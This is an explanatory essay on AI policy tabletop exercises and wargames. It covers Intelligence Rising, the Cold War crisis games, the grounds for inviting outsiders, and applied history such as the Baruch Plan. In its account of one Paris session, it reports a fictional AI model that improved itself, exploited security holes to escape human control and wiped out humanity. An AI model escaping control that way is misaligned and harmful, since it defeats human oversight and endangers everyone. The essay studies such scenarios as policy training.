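# Historians, investors, AI researchers and civil society in AI policy exercises

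## How an AI policy exercise works and who takes part

In an AI policy exercise, people rehearse responding to a fictional crisis involving artificial intelligence. They play the parts of governments, companies or other bodies and decide what to do as the crisis unfolds. The usual form is the tabletop exercise, a discussion that needs little more than a room, a few hours and a facilitator. Governments, think tanks and AI companies all hold these exercises. Some include only current government officials. Many also include former officials and outsiders who have never held a government post, such as AI researchers, historians, investors and campaigners from civil society (rights groups, unions, charities and professional bodies outside government and business).

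### A session in Paris

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, published in September 2025, follows one Paris session of the game Intelligence Rising. The twelve players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Their teams raced to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do almost any intellectual task a person can, though definitions vary.

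About an hour in, when the game had reached 2026, the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. Research breakthroughs then brought human-level AI within reach by 2027. No team had spent any of that turn's resources on safety research, and Gruetzemacher warned that a catastrophe would happen eventually, even if the teams avoided a war. The teams kept racing, and in 2027 one of them deployed a powerful model without being sure that it was safe. The model improved itself, found security holes that let it escape human control, and eventually wiped out humanity with novel nanotechnology.

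Gruetzemacher told TIME that the aim was for players to leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". He did not offer the ending as a forecast. The game's designers expect powerful and dangerous AI within a few years and wrote that expectation into the rules, so the ending is poor evidence about what real AI will do. It is somewhat better evidence about how a dozen informed people behave under those rules, though it comes from only one session.

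### Scenario, roles, turns and rulings

Every exercise starts from a scenario, an invented situation in which the players take roles. In Intelligence Rising, the scenario is a near-future world with a few leading AI powers. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version of the game with eight roles: the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent. Players had to pursue their character's goals within real-world limits, but without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one in ten of a player's actions should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening.

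Language models can fill roles in place of people. IQT, a technology investor that works with US intelligence agencies, has built a prototype in which models play allies or adversaries, as *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes.

Each round of the game represents two years, and a session of about four hours usually covers ten to fourteen years, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a guide from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where the game began. In the fullest account of the rules, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each team commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves at once.

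In each turn, a team chooses policies and allocates research effort. Players may try any policy they can think of, but only two per turn. This cap limits how much a team can attend to at once, so a government that chooses a chip embargo and a naval deployment cannot also pursue a treaty that turn. Teams divide their research effort along a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which earlier ones. The facilitator keeps score of each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power, and these scores help determine whether a policy works. Teams can also make secret moves, which the facilitator resolves privately.

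The game needs a way to resolve conflicting moves. In the 2020 version, dice decided whether research succeeded, with one die for each unit of talent a team had put into a project. No dice table covers everything players invent, so much of the game depends on the facilitator's judgement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators ruled differently, for example, on what happens when a state nationalises a company and on how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be. The safety ruling is important because the game can end with human extinction.

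The facilitator reports the results in a "world update", which becomes the starting point for the next turn. The scenarios can become strange. In one early game, unemployment in 2035 was 17.1%, and the public was mostly content and living on a universal basic income. An AGI existed, with estimates of the chance that it was safe ranging from 25% to 75%, and China was planning a small city on Mars.

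A closing discussion, or debrief, follows. The facilitator reveals whatever was secret, and players judge how well they met their character's goals and say where they thought a ruling was wrong. Avin and colleagues treat this as a check on the facilitator's own biases and gaps in knowledge. In many exercises the organisers then write an after-action report on what participants decided and argued, and people who weren't there seldom have much other information about what happened. Such records can be sparse. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, but the facilitators had filled in the standard record form for only 17 of them. The three facilitators had also helped to design the game and co-wrote the study, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

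### Wargames, scenario workshops and track 2 dialogues

People use "wargame" loosely for nearly all of these exercises. Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort them mainly by size. In a decision game, the smallest kind, players spend an hour or two answering questions about a prompt, and their answers usually don't change the story. Tabletop exercises are larger, and full wargames are the largest. A full wargame can run for a week or more, takes months or even a year to prepare, and needs a separate staff of adjudicators.

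Whether players face an opponent distinguishes a tabletop exercise from a wargame more than size does. In a simple tabletop exercise, everybody can be on the same side, for example as members of one cabinet, and react to news that the facilitator reads out. In a wargame with opposing teams, the bad news comes from other players, who are also reacting. Intelligence Rising has opposing teams, but its makers call it a tabletop exercise, so the two categories overlap.

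In a scenario workshop, participants sketch several plausible futures and ask how a plan would fare in each, without playing roles. Herman Kahn pioneered the method at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, and the oil company Shell made it famous during the 1973 oil crisis.

A track 2 dialogue also has no fictional scenario. Non-officials from different countries meet as themselves to discuss a real matter between their governments. If officials attend in a private capacity, the meeting is called track 1.5. Because participants speak as themselves, their remarks carry different weight from those in a wargame. A Chinese researcher who tells a track 2 meeting that Beijing might accept inspections is giving an opinion about Beijing, while an American who offers to accept inspections when playing Beijing in a wargame is making a move in the game.

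### The Situation Room, from 2022

Officials also run exercises among themselves. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, told TIME that he began a scenario-planning process in 2022 to prepare for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials met in the White House Situation Room and tried to anticipate what the United States and China would each do, including by "playing them against each other to see how the race might unfold". Sullivan said the participants included representatives of the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

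All of these are parts of the federal government. The list may be incomplete, but it includes no AI company, university or civil society group. The absence of companies is a little awkward given Sullivan's later remarks. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), an interview from his last days in the post, he stressed that private companies were developing AI outside government and security clearances, unlike atomic weapons, space technology or the internet. His officials may well have consulted those companies by other routes. The details remain classified, and Sullivan would not tell TIME how the exercises ended, so there is no way to compare the officials' choices with those of the players in Paris.

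### The crisis games of 1960 and 1961

The practice of seating professors beside serving officials dates from the Cold War and is most often associated with Thomas Schelling, an economist and strategist who worked at Harvard and RAND. Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers* recalls his remark that nobody, however careful, can list the things that would never occur to them. In a game, other players can raise those things.

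Others also helped invent the format. RAND's social scientists had run political games in the 1950s, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held its first in 1958. *The Political Exercise* (Bloomfield, 1961) describes MIT's second game, run with Harvard's help in September 1960. The scenario was a revolt against a pro-Western government in a poor country. Two teams of seven played the American and Soviet governments, each with a military adviser, and most of the players were men with "distinguished reputations in diplomacy or scholarship or both". A control group of umpires and consultants played the rest of the world. The teams never met during play. They sent written moves to the umpires, who combined them into a new situation and sent it back to the teams.

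The umpires wanted to study a military confrontation, but both teams kept avoiding one. So on the second night the umpires moved the clock forward and presented each side with losses it could not accept without at least considering sending troops. Bloomfield is open about this. The intervention shows how much the people running a game can change its plot, even with very distinguished players.

A year later the method reached the top of the US government. On 22 August 1961, days after the Berlin Wall began to go up, the assistant secretary of defense Paul Nitze sent a secret memorandum to a list of proposed players. Nitze (1961), in *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation*, credited the scheme to Schelling and two MIT professors, Lincoln Bloomfield and Max Millikan. A red team and a blue team of four would play the Soviet and American governments over a long weekend. In each of four sessions,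 both teams would write a strategy covering their next moves, the moves they expected from the other side, and how they would respond. A control team would then carry both strategies forward in time, add other countries' actions, and give each side its own version of events, because their intelligence differed. After the fourth session the teams would read each other's papers, and the weekend would end with a general discussion.

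Intelligence Rising has much the same structure as the Cold War games, with hidden simultaneous moves, a referee who plays the rest of the world, and a debrief that reveals the secrets. The instructions to players have changed more. Schelling's *Experimental Games and Bargaining Theory*, a Cold War article that went online in 2011, notes that players may act as they believe their country would act, or as they believe it ought to. The Berlin teams were to look for the best strategy consistent with each side's objectives, without imitating either government. In the earlier 1960 game, the Moscow team was to be realistic, while the Washington team could depart from existing policy. Players in Intelligence Rising are asked to imitate the actors they represent. Readers need to know which instruction the players had before they can draw conclusions about real governments from an exercise.

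Nitze's memorandum also contains a warning that would suit most AI exercises. The organisers did not expect the game to predict outcomes or test policies, and they wanted players to agree beforehand not to take its course of events too seriously. The game was valuable because it gave planners experience of the problem.

The catalogue entry *BERLIN CRISIS Game* (1961) dates the game to 8–11 September and mentions another at Camp David at the end of the month. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, says that players later spoke of how much the game had influenced them in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Their recollections are weaker evidence than a measured effect would be.

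Nitze's list included McGeorge Bundy, the serving national security adviser; Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state; and Henry Kissinger, then a professor at Harvard. But Nitze put Kissinger under "White House", so he was an outsider only in a narrow sense. The MIT games drew on a wider range of people. In *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, Barringer and Whaley (1965) counted 148 players across nine games held since 1958: 69 from government and the armed forces, 57 academics (nine of them students) and 22 from private life. The private players who answered the survey included a clergyman and a practising lawyer.

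### Who gets invited

These exercises are "elite" in that players take part by invitation only and the public cannot watch. Organisers choose players for their rank or expertise. Nitze even used a cover title, "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning", because he thought news of the game could do damage. Exercises now commonly use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may report what was said but not who said it or who was there.

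MIT invited 60 of its 148 players as experts on a region, 59 as experts on weapons and 29 as generalists, and did not invite most of them back. The briefing slides for Intelligence Rising, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, tell players that they are there because of their "unique background in the development or regulation of AI technologies". But Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that groups heard about the game by word of mouth and came mostly from circles already interested in AI risk. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement much concerned with such risks. The other 38 were for existing groups, including seven think tanks or NGOs, seven university courses, four AI companies and two insurers. The breakdown has no separate category for government, although three games fall under "other". In March 2025, Gruetzemacher still hoped to bring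 the game to the Trump administration, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*. The venture capital firm Lux Capital runs its own role-played scenarios, with players including venture capitalists and engineers.

The choice of participants affects what people learn from an exercise. Barringer and Whaley concluded that the MIT games mostly made players more aware of things they already knew, and that what a player learned depended largely on that player's knowledge and preoccupations. When 74 players were asked what had been unreal about the games, 12 named the choice of participants or the roles they had received, while 38 complained about the control team.

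The choice of players may also affect how a game unfolds. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reports that in RAND's games of the 1950s, mathematicians were quick to use nuclear weapons while social scientists held back. A veteran of the early-1960s crisis games told the broadcaster WGBH that control teams fed players misinformation to provoke them into aggressive moves, and that it rarely worked. He put this down partly to the sort of people who reach high office, who he said would not be reckless even in a game. He also mentioned the strong taboo at the time on American and Soviet troops shooting at each other, which may explain the players' restraint just as well.

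TIME lists three categories of player for the Paris session but does not give the number in each. "Academics" could include a historian of the Cold War or a professor of computer science. TIME also does not report who sat on which team, so readers cannot tell whether the former officials or the AI researchers wanted the chip embargo.

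## What entitles an outsider to take part

Organisers mostly label participants by where they work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), an account of a roundtable in the US Capitol in September 2025, sorts about 80 participants into government, national security institutions, academia, industry and civil society, but doesn't explain why the organisers invited any of them.

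### Knowledge, stake and mandate

An organiser might invite someone for any of three reasons. The person may have knowledge that bears on the decision, a stake in it because it may affect them, or a mandate from other people to speak. A mandate can come from an election, an appointment or a members' vote, and whoever gave it can usually take it back.

A person can have knowledge, a stake or a mandate without having the other two. An engineer who retired from an AI company, sold her shares and represents nobody has only knowledge. A translator whose work a language model is about to replace has a stake but may not know how the model works. The head of a translators' union can have a mandate from thousands of people without ever having worked as a translator.

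A game's decisions bind nobody, so no translator loses a job when a fictional cabinet automates translation. A union officer who plays the president of China isn't speaking for her members, though her bargaining experience may make her good at the part. If a game only trains its players, knowledge is probably enough to entitle an outsider to take part. Stake and mandate start to matter when people speak as themselves, as in a debrief or a track 2 dialogue, and when organisers take the results to a real government as advice.

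### Doing the work and talking about it

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) considered what sort of knowledge entitles someone to take part in public decisions with a technical side, such as whether British beef was safe to eat. Earlier research had shown that certified scientists were not the only people with something useful to say on such questions, but it had not settled how far to widen participation. Collins and Evans proposed limiting it to people with relevant specialist experience, whether or not they had a degree.

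They took their main distinction from their own fieldwork. A sociologist studying a science usually begins with no expertise in it. After enough time among the scientists, the sociologist may acquire interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with them and analyse what they do. Contributory expertise is enough to add something to the science itself. Collins is the usual example of someone with only interactional expertise. He spent years among physicists searching for gravitational waves, and a reviewer for American Scientist writes that he can discuss the subject in a way that passes for expertise, although he can't perform the experiments or work through the mathematics.

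Contributory expertise doesn't require a certificate. After the Chernobyl disaster, radioactive fallout contaminated the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and government scientists had to work out how to treat the sheep. The local farmers knew a great deal about how hill sheep live and where rainwater runs, and they had kept sheep near the Sellafield nuclear plant for decades. Collins and Evans, drawing on the sociologist Brian Wynne's study of the case, judge that the farmers' contributory expertise exceeded the scientists' in some respects, but the scientists were reluctant to take the farmers' advice.

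Credentials also do not carry over from one field to another. Collins and Evans count scientists outside their own specialism as ordinary citizens, with nothing special to offer on the technical question. This is awkward for many AI exercises. An eminent machine-learning researcher who plays China's defence chief has contributory expertise about AI models but, in most cases, none about the Chinese army.

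The kind of expertise an exercise needs depends on the job. Contributory expertise matters most for the people who write the scenario and rule on moves, so someone who works on the safety of advanced AI should make the safety ruling in Intelligence Rising, or at least check it beforehand.

Players often don't all need to understand each other's fields. Collins and Evans argue that when two groups of experts combine what they know, only one of them needs interactional expertise in the other's field. If an AI researcher understands how a cabinet reaches decisions, she can fit what she knows into the discussion even if no minister could explain how a company trains a model. She then has to combine the two, since nobody else in the room can. If no player understands both fields, the facilitator has to do this while also running the exercise.

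A player with only interactional expertise can sound just like someone who does the technical work, and a game contains no experiment that would expose the difference. A room of fluent generalists may therefore agree easily and be wrong about the technology.

Collins and Evans also describe "referred expertise", which comes from having contributed to a related field. Their example is the manager of a large physics project who has never worked on that project's science but has worked as a scientist in another field. A former nuclear arms negotiator in an AI exercise is in much the same position. He may know nothing about AI chips, but he knows what it is like to bargain over inspections with people who don't trust him.

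Collins and Evans admit a large gap in their scheme. They say almost nothing about which fields are relevant, and an organiser has to judge that before judging who is good within a field. The relevant fields were fairly obvious in the case of the Cumbrian sheep, but it is much less obvious whether the history of nuclear weapons or a career in venture capital bears on an AI crisis, and a definition of expertise won't settle that.

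They do keep knowledge apart from stake. In their diagram of a technical decision, scientists appear twice: as specialists in the technical half, and as citizens and stakeholders in the political half. The diagram has no separate place for mandate. The closest they come is to suggest that a group unable to discuss the issue in the experts' terms should have a representative who can. For the farmers, this might have been a Greenpeace scientist. Such a person could have put the farmers' case well without having their permission to speak for them. An organiser who wants to know what the farmers would accept needs someone the farmers chose.

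### Six kinds of outsider

The table applies the three grounds to typical cases. Individuals vary a good deal, especially in the knowledge column.

| Outsider | Knowledge | Stake | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historian | Contributory in historical research; at best interactional in government or AI | A citizen's | None |
| Venture investor | Contributory in judging and funding companies; often interactional in AI | Financial, if the fund owns shares in companies that the decision affects | From the fund's backers to invest their money, which is no mandate on policy |
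| Company AI researcher | Contributory in AI, within a specialism | Salary, career and often shares | None, unless the employer sends them to speak for it |
| Academic AI researcher | Contributory in AI, within a specialism | Research funding and reputation, besides a citizen's stake | None, unless some body has appointed them |
| Union officer | Contributory in bargaining; often knows the members' work well; knowledge of AI varies | Mostly the members' jobs, and the union's own future | From the members, on matters of work |
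| Digital rights group | Contributory in law or in documenting harms; often interactional in AI | Mostly that of the people it speaks about | From its members, if it has any; none from the wider public |

Four of the six normally have no mandate on policy. The union officer has the clearest one, but it covers only pay, dismissals and working conditions, and gives her no special authority on chip exports. The rights group's mandate is less clear. It may know more than anyone else in the room about how police forces use face recognition, but the people scanned by the cameras have seldom had any part in choosing the group. If people affected by a decision should have a say in it, a principle that itself needs defending, then a knowledgeable campaigner is only a partial substitute for them.

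In practice, knowledge seems to get people invited more often than stake or mandate does. In May 2026 the California retreat centre Sunnylands and RAND held a three-day meeting that included a simulated "cyber surprise". Sunnylands (2026) lists the guests as senior national security officials from six federal agencies, senior congressional staff, top researchers and leaders from several AI labs. It mentions no union or rights group. That may be sensible for an exercise about a cyberattack, which first needs people who can work out what has happened and stop it. The same guest list would make less sense for an exercise about mass unemployment.

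### People who fit several categories

The table puts each outsider in one category, but some of the best-known people in AI policy belong to several. In June 2023 the British government made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chair of its AI taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute and then the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register last updated in February 2025, shows that he remained a general partner at the investment firm Plural. He sold his shares in Anthropic and other AI companies as a condition of the post. The register gives an end date of 9 December 2025 for his term, but the AI Security Institute's website still named him as chair in June 2026. In May 2026 The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* called him a tech investor who co-founded the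 institute. His government post makes him an official as well as an investor.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments commissioned after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. He also sits on the AI Security Institute's advisory board. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, announced that the institute had published the principles behind the review. An organiser who invited Hogarth as the investor and Bengio as the academic might not realise that both have held posts at the same British government body. Bengio's mandate from governments is limited to leading a summary of the science, and it doesn't authorise him to speak for any of them.

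David Sacks, who founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a post widely known as "czar". He took it part-time and stayed at his fund, according to GZERO Media's *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar*. His status as a special government employee limited him to 130 days, according to DL News' *President Trump’s crypto czar is stepping down*. In March 2026 the White House announced that he would co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) (*President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026). Trump gave the czar's title to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in October, as Duster reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

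It is hard to say whether Sacks is now an outsider. PCAST draws its members from outside the federal government, which suggests he is. Yet he chairs a presidential council, and in September 2026 the headline of CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him a "top Trump adviser on AI". An organiser could truthfully list him as an investor, a former official or a presidential adviser, and readers would judge his remarks differently under each label.

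Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and paid for the Capitol roundtable. At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, he called for AI companies to slow down, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Hashim (2026) reports in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* that Sacks has lately opposed calls for the government to coordinate a slowdown. Both men are technology investors, so an exercise that reserved one seat for "an investor" could get either position.

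The New Delhi meeting also raised a reason for inviting investors that fits none of the three grounds. The moderator, Eileen Donahoe, a former US ambassador who now runs a venture firm, wanted to give investors a real part in AI safety, presumably because they can put pressure on the companies they fund. Tallinn replied that investors have little influence left over the leading AI companies, which can easily replace any investor who walks away. Organisers sometimes want people present because they can carry out or block a decision, but this practical reason for including them gives them no particular right to be heard.

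People can also change category between an exercise and the publication of its report. Jade Leung, who once led the governance team at OpenAI, was the British prime minister's full-time adviser on AI until September 2026. She then became vice-chair of the AI Security Institute and a part-time fellow of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Matt Clifford, another former prime ministerial adviser, was chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, when he accepted a lobbying job at Anthropic. He planned to keep both positions. On 4 September 2026 the chair of the parliamentary science committee objected in a letter (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford left ARIA three days later, as Times Higher Education reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair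 over Anthropic role* (2026).

### Stating the ground for each invitation

A "non-governmental" participant is only someone who held no government post on the day of the exercise. They may still depend on an employer, a fund or a donor with an interest in the outcome. An AI company and its researchers are non-governmental, yet the company may be one of the parties in the scenario.

Even a stated ground for taking part can be too general to help. AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026) notes that the order establishing PCAST requires "diverse perspectives and expertise", which bases membership on knowledge. But Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026) reports that almost all of the first 13 members were current or former chief executives of major technology companies. They certainly know the industry, and many also have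 a large stake in what the president decides about it. A ground written for the council as a whole doesn't distinguish their knowledge from their stake.

Organisers would do better to record what entitles each person to take part. For a company researcher, they might write that she knows how to train large models, owns shares in her employer and speaks for herself. This would help readers interpret what people said. Suppose a union officer says in a debrief that dockworkers would strike against an automated port. She may be making a forecast from her experience of disputes, which could be wrong, or reporting a position her members have voted on.

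Organisers can follow the Chatham House Rule and still publish how many people they invited on each ground, as long as they name no one. Barringer and Whaley did part of this for the MIT games, although all the grounds they counted were kinds of knowledge. In a game with a dozen players, a detailed entry for the only union officer would identify her, so organisers of small exercises would have to publish totals and keep the full entries private.

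## What historians contribute, and when past cases mislead

Historians can offer an AI exercise their knowledge of past events, most of which had nothing to do with AI. The case for inviting them depends on whether people can learn anything useful about an AI crisis from past crises, and whether historians draw better lessons from those crises than officials do on their own.

Applied history is the deliberate use of past cases to inform a present decision. The political scientist Graham Allison and the historian Niall Ferguson set out the idea in 2016 in the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto*. They wrote that an academic historian begins with a past event and tries to explain it, while an applied historian begins with a choice someone faces now and searches the record for precedents. They wanted the White House to have a council of historians like its Council of Economic Advisers.

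### Neustadt and May's steps

The best-known method comes from *Thinking in Time* (1986), by Richard Neustadt and Ernest May of Harvard. They noticed that officials in a crisis jump straight to deciding what to do, often with an unexamined analogy in mind. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes the steps they devised to slow officials down.

Officials first list what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. The presumptions need the most attention, because people easily mistake them for facts. One check, "Alexander's Question", is to ask what new evidence would change a presumption.

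When someone offers an analogy, officials write it at the top of a page and list similarities in one column and differences in the other. May's rule of thumb was that anyone who can't find at least three of each should consult a historian.

Officials also ask how the issue arose, tracing it from the beginning to see what changed, when and why. May, Neustadt and Zelikow, who invented the method, call this "issue history" in *Reasoning from History* (1996), the outline of their Harvard course. They consider it a better use of the past than analogy because it is less burdened by what the public already believes. Most people nonetheless expect a historian in a crisis meeting to offer analogies.

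Neustadt and May's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and the comparison helped turn Kennedy against the strike. The advisers also raised the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade but dropped them as less instructive. Donato grants that crediting history with defusing the crisis would be simplistic. Neustadt and May chose the case knowing how the crisis had ended, so it illustrates their method but does not test it.

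### The attempt to control atomic energy

In January 1946 the US secretary of state set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee asked five consultants to draft a policy. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, led the technical thinking. The other three were company executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of the chemical firm Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric.

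*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reconstructs what happened next, with AI in mind. The consultants finished the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March. They believed inspections alone would not be enough, because much of the work needed for a power station is also needed for a bomb. They proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own all uranium mines and refineries and run every activity with a military use. Any national uranium mine would then be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to guess what it was for. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would gain a large advantage if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages and keep working on bombs until the authority existed.

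President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work, and he changed it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", in a speech that Williams (2005) revisits for the Carnegie Endowment. Baruch's version removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment. It left mining and refining to private industry and began with a survey of Soviet resources. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

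Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and the veto would stay. In December ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect ended the plan. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan would have failed even without Bernard Baruch's vanity and mistakes. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the US government would have looked to the Soviet government like a threat to its survival. Many American policymakers wanted the bomb to defend Europe, and expected to keep their monopoly for years. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, an AI exercise built around Baruch's mistakes would wrongly teach players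 that a better negotiator could have saved the plan.

Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They therefore put less weight on the outcome than on how the people involved formed beliefs and chose strategies.

### Nuclear technology beside AI

Zaidi and Dafoe's comparison with AI easily passes May's test of three likenesses and three differences. In both cases, people recognised early that the technology was powerful but were very unsure what it would do, and many feared for human survival. States competed over both technologies, and both rested on complex, fast-moving science. There are more differences than likenesses, and the table gives the main ones.

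| | Nuclear technology in the 1940s | AI, as Zaidi and Dafoe saw it in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops it | States | Mostly private companies |
| Secrecy | Heavily guarded, though the basic science was known | International, widely held and public |
| Economic use | Unclear, and confined to a few places | Already worldwide, in many fields |
| Evidence of danger | Two destroyed cities | Subtle or theoretical risks, perhaps with no visible disaster beforehand |
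| Checking compliance | Easier: others can detect tests, and controlling supplies disrupts little industry | Harder |
| Military value | Levels off once a state can retaliate after any first strike | No obvious limit |
| Great powers | Recent allies with incompatible economic systems | Less directly opposed, and better informed about each other |

Two of these rows are now out of date, because the AI case has become more like the nuclear one in both respects. In 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to selected organisations and withheld it from the public, so the most advanced AI is less open than it was. Relations between the United States and China are also bad enough that Ferguson calls them a second Cold War.

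The rows on economic use and compliance matter more for anyone who wants to revive the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. In 1946 an international authority could have taken over the world's uranium with little effect on ordinary business, but taking over the world's advanced chips would affect it more.

### Ferguson's case for détente

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among about five companies and the other between the United States and China. He argues that the American government has chosen not to regulate AI and that there is little sign of an arms control agreement with China. He compares the companies to the mafia families that fought over the narcotics trade in the 1950s and 1960s, and the two governments to the superpowers on their way to the Cuban missile crisis.

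Ferguson fears that the missile crisis of this Cold War will be over Taiwan. Mythos and a rival model from OpenAI gave the United States a lead of at least six months, which he likens to its atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. China might seize control of Taiwan's chip factories before the United States could exploit that lead. To prevent this, he wants the companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He also wants the American and Chinese governments to agree on arms control, including a non-proliferation regime for models as capable as Mythos.

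Ferguson's argument is weakest on why China would agree. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up. He argues that China needs to talk now because it is behind, and that it has more to fear from the United States today than the Soviet Union had from Truman, who showed restraint. But the Soviet Union was also behind in 1946, and it chose to build a bomb. Ferguson doesn't discuss the Baruch Plan, the closest precedent for the offer he has in mind. Greater fear might lead China either to bargain or to race harder.

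Dodge and Hochberg (2026) presume the opposite, that Beijing favours arms control on AI partly because it intends to cheat. Neustadt and May would have listed both views of China as "presumed" and then asked Alexander's Question: what new evidence would change them? Dodge and Hochberg should be less confident if China let foreign inspectors into its data centres, as should Ferguson if it refused inspections that bound both sides equally.

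Other critics reject the nuclear comparison itself. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. It argues that countries are competing over chips, factories, talent and energy, which arms control is not equipped to handle. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also finds traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI, and proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology whose contributors include Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, challenges the idea that the two countries are in a zero-sum arms race.

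OpenAI looks to other precedents, such as the marine chronometer, a clock invented for commercial navigation that also transformed naval warfare. The example is fair, though an AI company has an obvious interest in having its product compared to a commercial invention rather than a weapon.

The objection about counting is strong against the treaties of the 1970s, which capped numbers of missiles, but weaker against the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, which proposed controlling uranium, an input. Some of AI's inputs are also scarce and physical, and Ferguson himself lists advanced chip factories and lithography machines among the limits on the race. Someone who knows only the later treaties might dismiss the whole nuclear comparison too soon.

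Issue history would trace the AI dispute itself rather than nuclear weapons. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three months later the Commerce Department rescinded President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, two days before it was due to take effect, saying it would have stifled innovation. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary review before release. These events suggest that the wish to stay ahead has shaped American policy at least as much as doubts about verification have. A player cast as the American president would probably learn more from this timeline than from the Baruch Plan.

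### How well leaders and experts use the past

Leaders draw on history whether or not a historian is present. When Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950, he reversed a policy that his National Security Council had endorsed only months earlier. A New York Review of Books review of *Thinking in Time* attributes the reversal partly to his habit of drawing false analogies.

Korea then became the analogy for Vietnam. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. He used declassified records and interviews with former officials, and compared the options President Johnson had with what each analogy implied. The Korean War implied that American force could save the South, but also that too much force would bring in China. This matches what Johnson did, which was to escalate gradually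 and reject the harshest options. Khong concluded that analogies had shaped the decisions and were not just used in speeches to justify them.

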